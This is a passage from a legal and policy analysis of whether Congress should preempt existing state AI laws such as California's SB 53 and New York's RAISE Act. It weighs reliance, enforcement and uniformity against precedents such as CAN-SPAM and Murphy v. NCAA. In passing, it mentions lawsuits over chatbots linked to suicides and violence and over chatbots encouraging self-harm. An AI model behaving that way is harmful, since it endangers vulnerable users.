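| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Courts would have to decide | Probably falls | Probably safe | Safe |
| California SB 53 | Falls | Falls | Probably falls | Depends on "new" |

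### Is general law enough?

Defenders of the exemption argue that it keeps the laws that matter most. Frazier and Thierer list laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and product defects, along with common-law claims, among the remedies that would remain. They quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, saying "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." The Cato Institute adds that general law adapts better to new technology. Dean Ball's draft federal statute, which would restrict state rules for developers, likewise describes preserving state authority over "uses and deployments and laws of general applicability" as respect for federalism. His list includes contract and criminal law.

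This argument works well for fraud and intentional discrimination, where a company's choice of software is usually no defense, but less well where it is unclear whether an old law covers AI. Just Security accuses the industry of telling legislators that existing law is adequate and then telling courts that it does not apply. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that product liability law does not cover a chatbot because it is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. The exemption would let these lawsuits continue without settling either question. A state that passed a chatbot liability law to settle them could lose the exemption.

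Critics also say the exemption leaves out most of the AI laws states have recently enacted. That was true of the House moratorium almost by definition, since states had written those laws specifically for AI. The objection is weaker against the Great American AI Act draft, which has a separate exception for deployment. By MultiState's count, most of the 2025 laws that bind private companies regulate deployers. It is weaker still against the FRONTIER Act.

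### Harms that companies fix during development

The draft's exception for deployment is useful only if courts can separate deployment from development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* that they can't. It says only developers have the training data and model weights needed to repair a biased or dangerous model, so state laws meant to prevent such harms inevitably reach development. Its examples come from civil rights, labor, children's safety, creative work and frontier risk.

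However, the draft preempts only laws "specifically regulating" model development. A law can give developers a reason to change their models without specifically regulating how they build them. If Illinois fines an employer for using a biased hiring tool, the employer may demand a better model or stop using the tool, but the state has regulated the employer rather than the developer.

The civil rights example is therefore mostly wrong about existing bans on discrimination, which would survive. The group makes a better point about evidence, noting that developers control the records that could show why a model treated people differently. A plaintiff could still seek those records through ordinary court procedure, but under the draft a state probably could not require developers to create them during training.

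On labor, the group says a state without power over AI development would be left with the blunt option of forbidding employers to use AI. HB 3773 is a counterexample because it lets employers use AI but bans discriminatory uses and requires notice. States could also hold employers responsible for illegal pay decisions, whatever software they used.

Child safety laws are the hardest to judge. The group says that companies can keep chatbots from encouraging self-harm only by training them differently. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that chatbot operators can use output filters, system prompts, parental controls and human review, and that many of them do not train models at all. It adds that Idaho's law shields model developers from liability for violations by a third party's chatbot service. Idaho's law therefore looks fairly safe from preemption. A stricter law that allowed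 no harmful answers would be at more risk, because filters miss some of them and compliance might then require retraining.

The newsletter also disputes Bullock's view that the draft would preempt Colorado's new act and Texas's TRAIGA. It argues mainly that the draft covers the development of AI *models*, while those states mostly regulate *systems*, the products that companies build with models. The draft's text supports this by expressly preserving rules on products that incorporate a model after its deployment. Bullock's view remains plausible where a state law covers the training of a model. TRAIGA's ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material could apply to someone who trains a model for that purpose, and the draft's definition of development includes choosing training objectives. Texas could respond that its attorney general may seek civil penalties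 only after a system is deployed.

For creative work, a law like the ELVIS Act can punish the use of a cloned voice without regulating training, but a law requiring developers to remove an artist's recordings from training data would very likely be preempted. The group is clearly right about frontier risk, since the three state frontier safety laws all regulate developers directly. Its examples are stronger evidence about laws that states may want to pass later than about most existing ones.

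Even a careful definition would leave some cases unclear. Just Security gives the example of AI agents that could fine-tune themselves while in use. The draft's definition of development ends at deployment, and it is unclear how it would apply to a model that keeps changing after release. A court might treat each update as a new model, or it might treat later training as something states may regulate.

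Bullock suggested the simpler solution of preempting only the frontier safety laws that the federal act would replace, and predicted that many of the draft's opponents would then support it or stay neutral. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Its ban would generally not cover laws on civil rights, labor, children's safety and creative work, regardless of where a court drew the line between development and deployment.

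## Do reliance and enforcement outweigh uniformity?

An exemption for generally applicable law would not cover SB 53, the RAISE Act or AB 2013, so Congress would need a cutoff date or a federal floor to spare them. The main argument for sparing them is that people already depend on them, while the main objection is that exceptions for California, New York and Illinois would leave a national standard far from uniform. Reliance is a good reason for a careful transition but a weaker reason to exempt these laws permanently.

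### Who relies on the enacted laws

Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House moratorium in May 2025. They warned that it would jeopardize "hundreds of existing and pending state laws," according to Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025), in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*. That count includes pending bills, but residents can rely only on existing laws.

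Some enacted laws protect residents directly. Alvarez cites Utah's H.B. 238, which extended the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The Senate version of the moratorium had no exemption for criminal law, so it might have prevented Utah from prosecuting under H.B. 238. Residents rely less directly on the frontier safety laws. A New Yorker benefits from an incident report only if it helps someone prevent a disaster, and a federal report with the same content would work as well. The loss to residents would therefore depend on how far the federal replacement falls short of the state laws.

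In June 2026, more than 200 state lawmakers from both parties in 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft Great American AI Act. They objected that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections," according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. Their objection is roughly true of AB 2013 but not of the frontier laws, since Bullock found that the draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53.

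Companies that have already paid to comply with state laws have relatively little to lose from preemption. A developer cannot recover what it spent on its SB 53 safety framework whether or not the law survives, and most of the work would carry over to a similar federal duty. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* points out that companies that use AI would still need inventories of their systems, vendor documentation and risk reviews. Auditors preparing for the Illinois law may have more to lose, because their new business depends on the mandate.

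Voiding enacted laws would waste some of the work state agencies have done to prepare. For example, the RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services a role in writing rules. But according to Roll Call, the June draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards and opt in to receive safety reports. Some of the states' expertise would therefore have remained useful. Bullock also doubts that Illinois has the capacity to run a complex audit program for out-of-state technology companies.

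People and states whose claims have already accrued have the strongest reliance argument. Suppose a developer misses New York's 72-hour reporting deadline in March 2027, and in June Congress bans states from enforcing such rules. New York could cite *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), in which the Supreme Court presumed that a new federal statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The developer would answer that a ban on enforcement covers all enforcement after June. Congress could prevent this dispute with one sentence preserving liability for earlier violations, even in an act that voids every state AI law.

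### What states enforced in 2026

States acted against AI companies repeatedly in 2026, but the clearest examples rest on older laws. In July, PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported that attorneys general were relying on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising statutes instead of new AI laws. On October 14, eight states filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* reports that they sued under their laws on unfair and deceptive practices.

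California's enforcement reached further into how OpenAI builds its models. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 15, he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). SB 53 addresses development and testing, but a state can also bring a claim about misleading the public under ordinary consumer law.

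This record weakens the argument that voiding AI-specific laws would end state enforcement. The eight lawsuits could continue under nearly every federal proposal, because those proposals would exempt general law in some form. Losing the frontier laws could still make later cases harder. Those laws require companies to publish safety frameworks, which let a state compare what a company promised with what it did. A federal act with the same publication duty would replace most of what states would lose.

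Colorado never enforced its 2024 act, which shows how little reliance an enacted law can create. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that same day, and three days later the court "fully blocked enforcement," Jung wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on the suits. Both accounts can be right if the court ordered the pause without deciding whether the act was lawful.

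### The case for one standard

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update. If that is right, the argument applies to state laws already enacted as much as to future ones.

Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the June draft as a step toward "a clear federal framework that promotes innovation" and protects Americans from new risks. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) gave a narrower reason for preemption in the FRONTIER Act: it matches the functions the act would take over. This reason supports displacing SB 53 more than displacing AB 2013, since the act has no general rule on training data.

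Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made the industry's case at a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026. He said some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information sites can use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also warned that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from difficult states. The age-verification conflict sounds real, but it comes from online safety laws, whereas the frontier laws mostly differ in strictness.

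CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Because the estimate covers preemption as a whole, it doesn't show how much voiding existing laws would add to the gains from blocking new ones.

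### If Congress spared the old laws

The most serious drawback of leaving existing state laws in place is that the strictest large states would keep setting national practice. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about that model in effect applies in Texas too. States could reduce the problem by accepting compliance with federal rules in place of their own requirements. SB 53 already lets California do this for incident reports if a federal reporting rule is at least as strict. Congress could require states to do this, but where the federal rules were weaker, a state's stricter law would have no practical effect.

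A cutoff date would also give states that acted early a power that other states lack. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. If Congress spared existing laws and blocked new ones, California could keep such rules, but Utah could not adopt them. Fiefia called three years, the length of one proposed preemption of state laws, "a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

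Congress could end the unequal treatment by letting the exception for older laws expire. It could also borrow from the Clean Air Act, which lets a state seek permission to set its own vehicle emission standards only if it had such standards before March 30, 1966. Only California qualifies, but other states may copy its standards. A similar AI law could let Utah adopt California's rules word for word, so companies would face at most two sets of rules.

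A future cutoff date might also prompt states to rush to pass laws before it. Congress can prevent that by choosing a date that has already passed, but a past date creates odd results. A cutoff of December 31, 2025 would spare SB 53 but not Illinois SB 315, Colorado's replacement act or Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026 after CCIA asked for a veto. It would also spare the original RAISE Act but not the amendments that New York's leaders had already agreed to make.

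There is little evidence so far that the threat of preemption makes states pass laws faster. According to MultiState, threats to withhold federal broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back in 2026. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that other states kept legislating but turned to narrower bills than the ones governors had vetoed or derailed. Neither case directly tests the effect of a cutoff date, because the main federal proposals did not exempt laws passed by a certain date.

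A federal floor needs no cutoff date, and the revised FRONTIER Act includes one, according to Trahan's November summary. Utah could then pass a strict law in 2027 on the same terms as California, and no state would need to rush. Attorneys general seem comfortable with this approach. In November, 45 of them from both parties backed the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which lets states continue their own work to protect children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026).

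A federal floor would not stop strict states from setting national practice, and it would let more states adopt strict rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to add their own. Courts could then strike down state rules that directly conflict with federal ones. Schruers wants a consistent standard for all 50 states, which a floor cannot guarantee.

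### Old laws that need repair

Exempting an existing state law from preemption can also make it harder to update. Suppose Congress exempts SB 53 as it stood in 2026, and California later finds that the law's definition of a critical safety incident misses a new kind of failure. If the legislature rewrites the definition, a developer could argue that the new text isn't exempt. California would have to choose between keeping a flawed definition it can enforce and adopting a better one it might not be able to enforce.

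This matters a great deal for the frontier laws, which Bullock describes as a foundation for later efforts. Bullock considers the loss of future state laws "by far the more important issue" in the June draft. On that view, a grandfather clause would save the existing laws but not the future ones, which matter more. Congress could reduce the problem by protecting amendments that clarify or lighten a duty, but states still could not respond to new risks with stronger rules.

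### What Congress has done before

Congress has faced this choice in other fields and has gone both ways.

| Federal act | Treatment of older state law | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sports betting act, 1992 | Spared betting schemes in a few states | Mostly August 1990 for state-run schemes; October 1991 for others |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act amendments, 1996 | Spared named Massachusetts and California provisions | Text in effect on September 30, 1996 |
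| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | Spared existing taxes on internet access | October 1, 1998 |
| CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | Displaced state email laws, except bans on deception | None |
| Toxic Substances Control Act amendments, 2016 | Spared existing limits on specific chemicals | April 22, 2016 |
| Food disclosure law, 2016 | Displaced state labeling rules for genetically engineered food | None |

The Internet Tax Freedom Act banned taxes on internet access, except those a state had "generally imposed and actually enforced" before the cutoff. Under a similar test, a cutoff in 2026 would not protect the RAISE Act, since New York could not enforce it before January 2027. Congress meant the ban to last three years but kept extending both the ban and the exception. It made the ban permanent in 2016 and let the exception end on June 30, 2020. By then, Texas and several other states had kept their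 taxes for more than two decades. The arrangement was workable partly because a tax on internet access was easy to identify. Bullock and Alvarez both stress that such taxes are a narrow subject compared with AI regulation.

Congress can preserve a state law exactly as it stood on a given date, as it did in credit reporting. It preempted state rules for companies that supply information to credit bureaus but exempted one subsection of Massachusetts law and one of California law as they stood on September 30, 1996. The California subsection forbids a company to supply information that it knows or should know is inaccurate. Because the exemption did not mention the separate provisions that let consumers sue, companies argued that federal law preempted those provisions. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Gorman v. Wolpoff & Abramson* in 2009, 13 years after the exemption. The 1996 act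 would also have let states pass stronger laws again from 2004, but Congress removed that provision in 2003. Congress could likewise remove a three-year limit on AI preemption.

The 2016 chemicals law offers the best model for sparing AI laws that need updating. It spared restrictions that states had imposed before April 22, two months before President Obama signed it, so states had no time to rush through new ones. It also protected any action taken under a state law in effect on August 31, 2003, so California could keep adding chemicals to the list for its 1986 warning law, Proposition 65. For newer state restrictions, preemption generally depended on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) taking up the same chemical. Like AI safety, chemical safety is a technical field in which federal rules can take years, and the EPA finished its ban on chrysotile asbestos only in 2024. The comparison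 is imperfect because a regulator can list chemicals one by one, while an AI model's capabilities change with each release.

The federal CAN-SPAM Act is a closer parallel for a state AI law that has not yet taken effect. In September 2003, California passed a law banning unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to receive it, and allowing lawsuits for $1,000 per message. Both laws were due to take effect on January 1, 2004, so the federal act displaced most of California's before anyone could rely on it. Businesses got a weaker national rule that lets them send messages until the recipient opts out. States kept their bans on deceptive email, and courts spent years deciding what those bans could cover, so businesses did not get complete uniformity.

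Vermont's food labeling law took effect on July 1, 2016, and lasted four weeks. General Mills had already announced that it would label its products nationwide because separate packaging for Vermont was impractical. Even one of the smallest states could set national practice, which supports the industry's argument about California. But the federal law voided Vermont's requirement immediately, and federal labels did not become mandatory until January 2022, so consumers lost a legal right to the information for more than five years. If Congress voids SB 53, it can avoid such a gap by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

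### *Murphy v. NCAA* and the limits on Congress

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 barred states from authorizing sports betting but spared existing schemes in a few states, including Nevada and Delaware. When Delaware tried to expand its betting in 2009, a federal appeals court held that it could offer only the kind it had run in 1976. New Jersey missed a one-year window to join the exempt states and later repealed parts of its betting ban, which led to *Murphy v. NCAA*.

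In 2018, the Supreme Court struck down the whole act because it gave orders to state legislatures, not because it gave Nevada special treatment. Congress may regulate people and companies directly, but it may not order state legislatures to pass laws or forbid them to do so. A federal appeals court had earlier rejected New Jersey's argument that the exceptions denied states equal sovereignty.

Under *Murphy*, a federal law can preempt state law only if it rests on one of Congress's constitutional powers and regulates private actors. A law's wording alone does not decide whether it meets these requirements. The Airline Deregulation Act says that no state may "enact or enforce" certain laws, but it meets them because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to set their own rates and routes.

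A ban on only future state AI laws needs particular care, because the most natural way to write it is to order legislatures not to pass AI laws after a certain date. If the act gave AI companies no rights or duties, it would look much like the sports betting law struck down in *Murphy*. Congress could instead provide that a frontier developer need not comply with any state audit requirement enacted after December 31, 2026. Ohio's legislature could still pass such a requirement, but a developer could refuse to comply and assert its federal right in court. That right would vary by state, since the developer would still have to undergo the audits required by Illinois's 2026 law. The Internet Tax Freedom Act created a right that varied in a similar way for years, but the Supreme Court has never reviewed it under *Murphy*.
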